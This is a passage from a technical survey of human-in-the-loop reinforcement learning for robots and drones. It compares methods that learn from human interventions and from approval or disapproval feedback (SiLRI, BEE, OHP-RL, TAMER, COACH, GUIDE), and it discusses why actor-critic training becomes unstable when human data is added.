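Here κ is the share of steps on which the agent acts badly and the human fails to intervene, ε is the human's own error rate, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. Suppose κ is 0.1 percent, ε is 1 percent, and ψ is 37 percent, the share measured for PVP in MetaDrive. The limit is then 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.0047, or 4.7 bad actions per thousand steps, of which the human would be responsible for 3.7.

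HIL-SERL can learn from its reward that a correction was poor, but this takes time. It also gains little from good corrections, even though it could have copied them. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, argue that the right balance between copying corrections and learning from reward changes within a single task. They analysed 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied a lot at points that required precision.

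Their method, SiLRI, trains a network to predict the human's average action h(s) in each state and how much the human's actions vary, σ(s). It then trains the actor to minimise:

[−Q(s, a) + λ(s)·‖a − h(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s))

Here a is the agent's action, and ‖a − h(s)‖² is its squared distance from the human's average action. The weight λ(s) sets how strongly the agent imitates the human in state s. Imitation has three quarters of the total weight when λ(s) is 3 and less than a quarter when λ(s) is 0.3.

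Another network learns λ(s), which sets how strongly the policy is pushed to imitate the human. For a robot arm whose actions have six dimensions, λ is raised wherever the squared distance exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1 and lowered elsewhere. A squared distance of 0.5 would therefore raise λ if the human is consistent (σ = 0.02, giving a limit of 0.22) but lower it if σ is 0.2, where the limit is 1.3. In two tasks for which Zhao and colleagues plot the average λ, it rose above 1 early in training, and in one of them it later settled at around 0.3.

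SiLRI reached 90 percent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it succeeded in all 15 test trials, while HIL-SERL succeeded in none and HG-DAgger in about half. During training, HG-DAgger's success on this task had fallen to 40 percent as poor corrections accumulated. A version of SiLRI with a fixed imitation weight also learned quickly at first and then got worse when trained to close a bin.

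In these tests HG-DAgger did at least as well as HIL-SERL, the reverse of what HIL-SERL's designers had found. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to their robots' larger range of movement, up to 30 cm along each axis instead of less than 10 cm. An agent that learns by trial and error needs longer to explore a larger space, and training lasted only 40 to 65 minutes. Imitation is therefore most useful early in training, or when the space to search is large.

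Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per success and the unskilled one 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed at around 74 percent late in training. HG-DAgger averaged 63 percent after an hour, but its range extended down to 40 percent. The comparison included only two operators, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

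SiLRI measures whether an overseer is consistent, not whether the overseer is right. If an overseer always swerves too far, σ will be small and the agent will copy the swerve closely. The training procedure would also need to change for dangerous tasks. Operators were told not to intervene the first time the arm went badly off course, and to let it explore until time ran out. This is acceptable in a safe workspace, but not when the next action could be catastrophic.

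### When only part of a correction is reliable

SiLRI uses one weight for the whole action, but a human may be precise about some parts of a movement and careless about others. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of people's corrections to a robot arm plugging in a phone charger, and found that it differed by a factor of about three across the arm's seven joints.

BEE starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network trained to turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. This model stays fixed, and a small policy learns to adjust its proposals. A separate correction model predicts how a human would change each proposal, with an average â and a spread σ for each dimension i of the action. BEE then limits the average over all dimensions of:

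(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Suppose the agent's action differs from the predicted correction by 0.1 in each of two joints. If the human's spread is 0.05 in the first joint and 0.15 in the second, the terms are 4 and 0.44. The agent has to stay much closer to the predicted correction in the first joint, while the critic has more influence over the second.

The correction model needs both the human's action and the proposal it replaced. On a task that involved hanging up a snack packet, a version that didn't use the proposal did worse than one with no correction model. A program that records only the executed action would lose the proposal.

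BEE averaged 91 percent success over three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 39 percent for the fixed model alone. RLT, an earlier method that also learns from corrections to a fixed model, averaged 57.5 percent with the same amount of robot data. Humans controlled 30.5 percent of BEE's training steps and 49 percent of RLT's.

HIL-SERL and SiLRI both scored zero on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried them, with the operator in control more than 90 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of how well they use corrections, because BEE's starting model had already learned from 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task, while the other two had to learn their policies from scratch within 90 episodes, or 45 in simulation. In a fairer test, Zhao and colleagues replaced BEE's separate limits with a single limit per state, similar to SiLRI's. Success was unchanged on the phone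 charger but far lower on the snack packet.

Plain imitation of the corrections made performance worse. The fixed model plugged in the charger 90 percent of the time, but after further training with DAgger, its success rate fell to 63 percent.

### Learning from the action the human rejected

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a preference. The human has shown that their own action, a_H, is better than the one the agent proposed, but it need not be the best available. In addition to ordinary reward-based training, OHP-RL trains the actor to minimise:

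w(s)·(‖a − a_H‖ − ‖a − a_rejected‖)

This pulls the agent's action a towards the human's and pushes it away from the rejected one. The gate w(s) sets the strength. In states where a human intervened, the gate's target depends on how much higher the critic rates the human's action than the agent's current one. If the ratings are 0.8 and 0.3, the target is 0.62, and if they are swapped, it is 0.38. In other states, training pushes the gate towards zero. With a constant gate of 0.5, success at pressing a bell fell from 100 to 76 percent.

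The rejected action can matter a great deal. Suppose a drone proposes to fly straight at a tree, and the overseer steers around it, to the left half the time and to the right the other half. On a scale from −1 to 1, these corrections are −0.5 and 0.5, and both are good. An agent that copies them by minimising the squared error learns their average, 0, and hits the tree. SiLRI would predict the same average but also a wide spread, so it would let the critic choose a side. That helps only if the critic has already learned that flying into the tree is bad. In OHP-RL, the sum of the two bracketed terms is 1 for flying straight and 0 for a turn of 0.5 in either direction, so the agent learns to turn even if the critic hasn't learned anything yet. PVP's label of −1 for flying straight has a similar effect.

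The table shows success rates without human help. The first four tasks come from the SiLRI experiments and the last three from those of Mo and colleagues.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% | not tested |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% | 27% | 67% | not tested |
| Hanging a knot | 53% | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | not tested |
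| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

HIL-SERL never outperforms SiLRI here, and it is usually far behind on the harder tasks. But in both sets of experiments, the designers of the newer method ran the comparison. HIL-SERL's designers reached 100 percent on different tasks, mostly with longer training. The last three tests also included a modified version of PVP that labelled only the first action of each takeover and gave it a value of 0.1. It matched OHP-RL on the bell but reached only 32 percent with the ball and 34 percent with the sandbag. Mo and colleagues conclude that influencing the critic alone is not enough. But research on that approach continues with *ReF-HIL* (2026), which shapes the critic's estimates for actions close to the human's.

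Mo and colleagues also tested corrections that only moved the arm away from danger, as overseers guarding against harm commonly do. In the main sandbag experiment, operators had moved the arm close to the path it should have taken. With the new corrections, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 percent and OHP-RL's from 68 to 52 percent. An overseer who turns a drone away from a wall may also leave it pointing away from its destination, and an agent that copies the turn learns to retreat. The agent then has to learn the task mainly from the reward. Even on the simple bell task, where operators gave more helpful corrections, OHP-RL succeeded only 34 percent of the time when its actor learned from the preferences alone.

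## Using human approval and disapproval as the learning signal

Giving evaluative feedback is less demanding than taking control of the agent. The person watches the agent and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad", and the algorithm turns each press into a number such as +1 or −1.

The agent receives the trainer's feedback as a number, without an explanation. "Good" might mean that the action deserves a reward, that it is the right thing to do in this situation, or that it is better than what the agent usually does. Algorithms built on different assumptions about what the feedback means can respond to the same key press in opposite ways.

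### Feedback as a reward

The simplest approach is to use the feedback as the reward and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues did this in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated artificial arm controlled by muscle signals. According to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, the trainer gave +0.5 or −0.5, and no feedback counted as 0. The method learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones from inconsistent feedback.

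An agent that treats praise as reward will learn to collect as much of it as it can. Suppose a drone is three steps from its goal, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the trainer gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. Flying straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, but moving forward and back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26. The trainer can close this loophole by giving −1 for each backward step, which cuts the value of the loop to 0.53, but has to anticipate every other loophole too. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier researchers often ran into such loops.

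Silence can also discourage correct actions. Once the critic predicts praise of 0.5 for a turn, a turn that gets no comment produces a temporal-difference error of −0.5, if nothing else has changed. The actor then makes the turn less likely, even though the agent has mastered it and the trainer has only stopped praising it.

### Feedback as something to predict

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's feedback. Its prediction for action a in state s is Ĥ(s, a). Whenever the trainer gives feedback h, TAMER computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and moves the prediction part of the way towards h. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

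TAMER ignores all later feedback, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences. The drone therefore gains nothing by flying back and forth, because stepping forward has the highest prediction in every position. TAMER also makes no update when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may be distracted or have left.

People can't rate each action separately when several happen every second. Knox and Stone's agent acted about every 150 milliseconds in Mountain Car, a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They therefore spread each piece of feedback over the roughly three actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

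Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. On average, their agents did better at first than agents trained with SARSA, but the better-tuned version of SARSA caught up after about five attempts. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task couldn't program, so the method doesn't require technical knowledge.

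### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues assume that people compare an action with the agent's usual behaviour. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a drone is approaching a wall, and flying on has a Q-value of 0, braking 6 and turning 10. The advantage of each action depends on what the drone normally does, so braking has an advantage of 6 if the drone always flies on and −4 if it always turns.

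| What the drone normally does | Advantage of flying on | Advantage of braking | Advantage of turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies on | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Brakes | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Turns | −10 | −4 | 0 |

A trainer who follows this pattern praises braking while the drone still flies at walls, then criticises braking once the drone has learned to turn. The trainer gradually stops praising turns as they become a habit, and can stop giving feedback without announcing that training is over. Animal trainers use similar strategies.

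COACH changes the actor's parameters θ by:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate, f is the feedback, and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more probable. Ordinary actor-critic training uses the critic's temporal-difference error in place of f. COACH gets f from the human, so it doesn't need a critic.

Suppose a trainer has been giving feedback of 0.5 for a turn, and the agent has learned to expect it. The table shows the size and direction of each method's update after the next piece of feedback, assuming the value of the next state stays the same.

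| Response to the mastered turn | Feedback as reward | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of 0.5, as before | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Weaker praise of 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Silence | −0.5 | no update | 0 |

TAMER handles missing feedback but not weaker praise, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed on a robot. Using TAMER, they trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many rapid rewards that added up to a large number, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying fell below the one for moving. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

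### Whether people judge against the agent's habits

To test their assumption about trainers, MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, participants rated it on a slider from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise.

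A program controlled the dog. In the first two rounds, the dog cut through the green cells, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, it always took the detour, so every participant rated the same first step.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
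| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the detour when it was an improvement and to criticise it otherwise. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but the ratings don't match the advantage exactly. If they did, a dog that always takes the detour would get 0 for taking it again, and a dog that had been taking the best route would get the harshest ratings. Instead, the mean ratings for these two dogs were both clearly negative and did not differ significantly. Participants had seen examples of all three behaviours beforehand, so they may have judged the dog partly by its habits and partly by the route they wanted.

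### COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to give feedback of −1, +1 or +4. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, so the program applied each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier.

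It also used eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent actions that let one signal adjust several of them. An action's share of a −1 or +1 signal halved about every 0.45 seconds after the action. For a +4 signal, the share halved about every 4 minutes, so a single press could reinforce nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following a ball. In the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach and then turn away from a ball, and separately to do the same with a cylinder. The robot combined these lessons by going back and forth between the two. In the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then gave feedback of +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the other two,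 partly because it forgot earlier lessons.

These trials show that COACH can work quickly with noisy camera input. They provide little evidence about ordinary users, because the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which kind of feedback the algorithm needed. MacGlashan and colleagues also do not report success rates over repeated trials.

### How episodic COACH handles other kinds of feedback

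COACH's convergence argument requires feedback equal to the true advantage or Q-value. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, ask what happens with three kinds of feedback that a trainer might give:

- **Reward feedback** is the immediate reward for the action, without regard to its later effects.
- **Policy feedback** is 1 if the trainer would have chosen the same action and 0 otherwise.
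- **Advantage feedback** is the action's advantage under the agent's current policy.

COACH can go wrong because it leaves out the discount factor γ, in effect treating it as 1. In one example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 9, but COACH still learns to go left. COACH also gives an update at the tenth step of an episode the same weight as one at the start, whereas the usual objective discounts later states.

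Shah and colleagues state in their abstract that COACH can behave sub-optimally under all three kinds of feedback, but in their detailed analysis they accept that it should converge under advantage feedback. Their argument that it can behave sub-optimally under policy feedback is also weaker than their argument about reward feedback. They give the same reason for both, but in a task that never ends, a policy that earns 1 on every step is the best one at any discount factor.

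Their alternative, episodic COACH, keeps a running sum e of the directions that would make each action so far in the episode more probable. It resets e to zero when a new episode starts. At step t it updates the policy by:

Δθ = α · γᵗ · f · e

Each piece of feedback thus adjusts every earlier action in the episode, and the factor γᵗ supplies the missing discount. The proof works differently for each kind of feedback:

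- With reward feedback, each action gets credit for all the discounted reward that follows it. On average this is its Q-value, so the updates match those of REINFORCE.
- With policy feedback, the algorithm treats the ones and zeros as the rewards of a new task. Agreeing with the trainer on every step earns the most, and disagreeing at step k loses γᵏ.
- With advantage feedback, the advantages of later actions average zero under the agent's own policy. They cancel out, leaving each action with its own advantage.

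In each case, episodic COACH climbs towards a local optimum, though it could stall at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the policy isn't the best nearby. In a 10-by-10 grid, episodic COACH and Q-learning both did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback because it looks only one step ahead. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback.

The proof for policy feedback assumes that the task never ends. If the task ends when the drone reaches a goal, the drone can again exploit the loophole of flying back and forth, because it collects more rewards of 1 by delaying its arrival. Giving 0 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, much as RLIF does with interventions, would remove the incentive to delay.

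The factor γᵗ also makes feedback weaker as an episode goes on. At 30 decisions per second and γ = 0.99, feedback given ten seconds into a flight has only 5 percent of the weight of feedback given at the start. A trainer who sees a drone do something dangerous at that point would want that feedback to carry more weight. Episodic COACH therefore seems better suited to short episodes than to long flights.

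### Inconsistent feedback and a changing task

These proofs also assume that the trainer follows one rule for giving feedback throughout. Advantage feedback changes as the agent learns, but in a way that COACH is designed to handle. Real trainers may also raise their standards, get tired or change their minds about what they want.

Suppose a trainer gives a searching drone +1 for exploring, then decides that it should head straight for the target and gives −1 for the same behaviour. If the replay buffer holds 6,000 steps with the old rating and 4,000 with the new one, the average rating is still +0.2. An algorithm that treats feedback as reward will keep the drone exploring, although the trainer now objects every time. Deleting old data would help, but it would also remove feedback that the trainer still agrees with.

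Zhang and colleagues describe a method called Advise that allows for occasional mistakes. It subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get Δ, and estimates the probability that an action is good as:

Cᐞ/(Cᐞ + (1 − C)ᐞ), where the raised triangle stands for Δ

C is the probability that any one label is correct. If C is 0.8 and an action has three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the estimated probability that the action is right is 98 percent. This method handles random labeling errors well but adapts slowly when the trainer changes their mind. After five "right" labels, the trainer needs to give five "wrong" ones to bring the estimate down to 50 percent.

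Trainers may follow different rules for giving feedback, even if each trainer's rule stays constant. Some people mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mostly punish. Silence from someone who mostly punishes may mean approval. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers could change what silence meant by changing the instructions they gave trainers, and that agents had to interpret silence accordingly to learn well.

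When a program adds human feedback to a reward from the environment, inconsistent feedback changes the task being learned. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, added the two to teach a humanoid robot to copy the movement of its right elbow with its left. The environment gave 1 when the two elbow angles were close and −0.5 when they weren't, and the person could add 1 or −0.5. A good position with mistaken disapproval therefore scored 0.5, the same as a bad position with mistaken approval.

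Mathewson and Pilarski suggest that a task definition that keeps changing in this way may make learning unstable, though they did not test this. The critic's target would keep changing, and actor-critic training has instabilities even with a fixed reward. Shah and colleagues raise a related concern about Q-learning with advantage feedback, where the policy and the feedback affect each other and so have to settle together. They suggest that gradually lowering the learning rate might help.

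### Giving control and feedback at once

An overseer may have to steer and rate the agent at the same time. In the elbow task, the person flexed and relaxed a wrist in time with the robot's right arm, and an armband sent the muscle signals to the learning algorithm as part of the state. Meanwhile, the person rated the left arm by pressing keys.

The 2016 experiments had one human subject. Learning from human feedback alone gave the largest errors, but combining it with the simple environment reward gave smaller errors than that reward alone. The subject found doing both jobs demanding. With one subject and few trials on the physical robot, the results only hint that combining the two signals helps.

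*Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017) reports a later study in which 13 people provided control, feedback or both for a simulated robot. Neither the final errors nor the quality of the control signals differed significantly between the three conditions. People tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the robot, but this difference was not significant either. The environment's reward was informative enough for the robot to learn without human feedback, so the task was poorly suited to showing how much feedback helps.

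The timing of feedback may matter more for safety. People gave noticeably less feedback when the target arm started to move, because they had to adjust their own muscles, and their reactions took about 0.66 seconds. An overseer steering a drone away from a wall would probably also have little attention left to rate the drone's behaviour. The program could instead treat the takeover as disapproval, as RLIF does.

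### Turning ratings into comparisons

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested real-time feedback on a larger scale. Fifty people with no training in the method watched agents play a bowling game, search a maze for treasure and chase an opponent. They rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse along a scale, and the program added the rating to the game's reward. It assumed that ratings lagged behind the agent's actions by one or two seconds, depending on the game. After ten minutes, a network trained on the person's ratings provided them instead.

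In the two maze games, success was up to 30 percent higher with human feedback than with the same algorithm alone. Agents did better when their trainers had scored well on tests of reaction speed and spatial reasoning, which suggests that the quality of feedback varies a lot between people.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) re-examined these ratings and found that people often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. A network trained to predict the scores can rank behaviours wrongly as a result. Suppose a trainer rates exploring 0.6 early on, but later rates it −0.2 and heading for the treasure 0.3. If three quarters of the ratings for exploring are early ones, they average 0.4, so exploring looks better than heading for the treasure.

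Ji and Chen therefore compare only ratings given within the same five seconds. Ten ratings in that window make 45 pairs, and the program counts a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5 percent of the scale. It then trains a reward network r so that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is:

exp(r(A))/(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

In the example, the late ratings now correctly show that heading for the treasure is better than exploring. Comparing ratings within a window may also suit feedback that depends on the agent's policy. Two advantages in the same state share the baseline V(s), so subtracting one from the other removes it. But the clips in a window usually show different states, so their baselines cancel only roughly.

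When the feedback came from the 15 people with the best test scores, agents trained on comparisons did better than GUIDE's in all three games after the human had left. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward network for each person and had all 50 networks vote on each pair. Agents trained this way did best overall, and in both maze games they beat agents trained on a detailed reward designed by experts.

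Voting removes individual trainers' quirks, but it could also remove a warning, because if only one trainer in 50 notices a hazard, that person's network gets one vote in 50. The experiments measured scores and success in games, so they don't show how the method would handle a rare danger that most people miss.

### What disapproval can and cannot prevent

Disapproval arrives too late to stop the action it refers to. With the one- to two-second delays in GUIDE, a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 10 to 20 metres before the feedback arrives.

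The agent must also find a better action by itself. Knox and Stone explain that TAMER explores because the trainer's criticism lowers the prediction for one action until another looks better. Suppose a drone can choose between five headings, three of which lead into obstacles. It might try all three before finding a safe one, and need several rebukes for each.

COACH may also need many rounds of feedback to change an action the policy strongly favors. For example, if a policy with two actions and one adjustable parameter chooses a dangerous action 90 percent of the time, a single feedback signal of −1 at a learning rate of 1 reduces this to 89 percent. A higher learning rate would work faster, but would also make a mistaken key press more harmful.

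Disapproval is more useful when the trainer can see danger coming before the agent does harm. If a drone approaches a wall too fast while it still has 40 metres to brake, the trainer can object and let it continue for a moment. The agent may then learn to slow down earlier, but a person or a blocker still has to intervene if it doesn't brake in time.

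## Why actor-critic training becomes unstable with human data, and what steadies it

Actor-critic training can become unstable even without human input. The actor changes its actions to raise the critic's estimates, while the critic's targets depend on the actions the actor would choose next, so an error in one network can cause errors in the other. In an example from *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (Parisi, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018), three of ten training runs failed to reach the best policy, even though the actor had only two parameters and the critic was a linear function.

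Human data adds other causes of instability. The table lists five, with the symptom an engineer would probably notice first.

| Cause | Likely symptom |
|---|---|
| An actor cloned from a human starts out with an untrained critic | Performance drops as soon as reinforcement learning begins |
| The critic overrates actions that are missing from the human data | Value estimates rise while success falls |
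| An on-policy algorithm learns from steps the human controlled | The policy changes abruptly after a takeover |
| The share of human data in each batch changes | A competent agent gets worse late in training |
| People correct similar behaviour inconsistently | Estimates for nearly identical actions never settle |

Several of these can happen at once, so a symptom only suggests where to look.

### A cloned actor with an untrained critic

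Behaviour cloning trains an actor but no critic, so if DDPG then takes over, its critic starts with random weights. Suppose a cloned drone policy correctly turns by 10 degrees in front of a wall. The new critic may arbitrarily assign a higher value to a 5-degree turn, and the actor will shift towards that smaller turn. The drone then stops visiting the states in which the cloned policy did well, so the critic gets little data that could correct its error.

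A common remedy is to freeze the actor temporarily and train only the critic. *HuMBLE* (2026) does this for walking robots trained with PPO, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. An untrained critic could quickly erode the style of movement the robot had already learned, so *HuMBLE* reuses a critic from an earlier stage of training. That critic had learned the values of a different policy, so *HuMBLE* trains it alone for 5,000 iterations before updating the actor.

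*ADEPT* (2026) freezes the actor for 20 epochs after cloning while keeping exploration narrow. It then trains the actor at a hundredth of the earlier learning rate and limits each policy update four times more tightly. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) also freezes the actor while it warms up the critic, before fine-tuning on real robots.

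Freezing the actor while the new critic warms up may not always be necessary. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), where the warm-up took only 0.5 percent of training, simulated robots generally did better afterwards if the critic could influence the actor during the warm-up, especially on harder tasks. But the actor also kept learning to copy recorded actions, which would have limited the damage from a bad critic.

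A warm-up is also limited because the frozen actor tries only actions close to those its policy already favors, so the critic learns little about any others. Once the actor starts to change, the critic again has to estimate the value of actions it has little data on.

### Overrated actions that nobody tries

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5. An actor trained to choose the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to choose actions that the critic overestimates.

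Ordinarily, an agent that overrates an action would try it, get a lower return than it predicted and correct the estimate. It can't do this with recorded demonstrations alone, or when an overseer replaces the action every time before it reaches the environment. Bootstrapping also spreads the error to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 1.5 adds about 0.9 to the estimated value of a state 50 steps earlier.

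*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026) describes a policy that collapsed under further training in a simulated cancer treatment. The agent chose drug doses between 0 and 1 and had to keep the tumour below 5 percent of its maximum size for 200 consecutive days, with drug-resistant cells in the minority. A policy cloned from a scripted teacher succeeded in all 30 tests. Dimitrov and Spigler then trained it further with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards randomness in the policy. Its success rate fell to zero within 1,000 updates in all 15 runs. TD3 failed in the same way.

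They then examined the critic of a collapsed agent. In 96 percent of the states along the teacher's successful path, the critic assigned a higher value to the collapsed policy's dose than to the teacher's. The difference was largest in the maintenance phase, which requires a precise dose of about 0.25.

The collapsed agent could easily have been mistaken for a good one, because it held the tumour steady for 700 days and ended with fewer resistant cells than the cloned policy did before the extra training. Dimitrov and Spigler could tell it had failed because they knew a better policy existed.

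The researchers accept that the critic's ranking doesn't prove what caused the collapse. They did not test a critic warm-up, so the damage may have begun with an untrained critic. SAC also never succeeded when trained from scratch, which suggests that the task is hard for this kind of method even when there is no cloned actor to damage.

### Learning on-policy from the human's steps

An on-policy algorithm assumes that the agent's own policy chose each action. Suppose the policy draws its steering commands from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A2C adjusts the mean in proportion to:

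advantage × (a − μ)/σ²

If σ is 0.1, one of the agent's typical actions is 0.1 from the mean, which gives a factor of 10. An overseer's action 1 unit from the mean gives a factor of 100. The agent would almost never choose an action ten standard deviations out, but the overseer may do so on every step of a takeover. The problem grows as the agent becomes more confident. Halving σ to 0.05 raises the factor for the overseer's action to 400.

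Liu and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they designed PACT. Training the actor to give the human's action a higher probability than its own action would have made updates unstable as σ, the standard deviation of the actor's action distribution, shrank, so they used the distance between the actor's mean action and the human's action instead.

In theory, an algorithm could correct for the mismatch by weighting each step by the ratio of the agent's probability of choosing that action to the human's. But the human's probabilities are unknown, and the weight would be close to zero for the corrections the agent most needs. Another remedy, which researchers have used for a single drone, is to leave the human's steps out of the actor's gradient.

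Off-policy methods have a version of this problem if their targets add up several rewards before bootstrapping. Suppose a five-step target begins with the agent's action and the overseer steers for the next four steps. The agent's action then gets credit for rewards the overseer earned. A one-step target instead combines the first reward with the estimated value of what the agent itself would do next.

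### Changing batches and inconsistent corrections

Suppose a replay buffer holds 5,000 human steps and 5,000 of the agent's own. A random batch of 512 contains about 256 human steps on average. After the agent adds another 490,000 steps, that average falls to about 5. This dilution, though unintended, leaves the human data with almost no influence.

Prioritised replay also changes the mixture, because it draws transitions more often when their temporal-difference error is large. The human share then depends on where the critic is currently wrong. Keeping human and agent transitions in separate buffers, and drawing a fixed share of each batch from each buffer, avoids both effects. The best share probably depends on the task and the quality of the advice. Researchers have compared 10, 20 and 100 percent advice for teams of drones.

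A steady mixture doesn't help if the corrections contradict each other. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the intervention times differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second) between viewings. For one operator, 13 percent differed by over 100 frames (3.3 seconds).

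Inconsistent interventions matter when they affect the reward. Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup slightly off centre. On one attempt, the operator takes over and the arm receives a reward of −1. On the next, the operator lets it continue, and it succeeds and receives 10. The critic has to fit both results to almost the same action. Its target also shifts when a trainer's standards of approval change.

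The takeover itself can also produce bad data. *ROVE* (2026) cites experiments in which a mismatch between the robot's posture and the operator's controls caused sudden jumps, followed by worse performance. It therefore treats human corrections as a mixture of good and bad actions.

### How far an anchor lets the agent drift

Many methods hold the actor near the human's actions with an anchoring term, a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. Let x be the distance between the agent's action and the human's. If the critic wrongly slopes upwards by k for each unit of distance, the actor minimises:

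−kx + λx²

The minimum is where the slope −k + 2λx equals zero, so the actor drifts by:

x = k/(2λ)

When the slope k is 4, the drift is 2 for λ = 1 and 0.2 for λ = 10, so an anchor reduces the effect of a critic's error but doesn't remove it. If bootstrapping inflates the slope to 400, the drift is 20 even with λ = 10.

How much drift is tolerable depends on the task. A steering error of 0.2 might be acceptable, but a change of 0.2 in a dose of 0.25 would not be. Dimitrov and Spigler's cloned policy collapsed even with an anchor weight of 10, perhaps because their task allowed so little error.

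The same term also holds back real improvement. Suppose the best action really is 1 unit from the human's, and the critic correctly rates actions by −(x − 1)². With the anchor added, the actor settles at:

x = 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, it goes halfway and gains 75 percent of the available improvement. With λ = 10, it goes 9 percent of the way and gains 17 percent.

*ReF-HIL* tested anchoring on a real robot that had to route two cables into slots. Its method normally applies no penalty to actions close to the human's, and after about 70 minutes the robot succeeded 90 percent of the time without help. When the agent was also anchored to a policy trained only on the human data, even for actions close to the human's, it succeeded 45 percent of the time and still needed a human for 11 percent of its steps. The policy it was anchored to succeeded 65 percent of the time. The comparison with and without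 the anchor used one training run each.

SiLRI and BEE measure how consistent people are and vary the strength of the anchor accordingly. That measurement can itself become unstable. If BEE's correction model trains too long on a few corrections, it may greatly underestimate how much people vary. Shrinking the estimated spread from 0.05 to 0.005 makes the penalty 100 times stronger. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues update the model only after a set number of new corrections.

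### The Cycle-of-Learning experiments

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, studied the transition from cloning to reinforcement learning by removing one part of their method at a time. The method, called Cycle-of-Learning, works as follows:

1. A person performs the task, and the recordings go into a permanent buffer.
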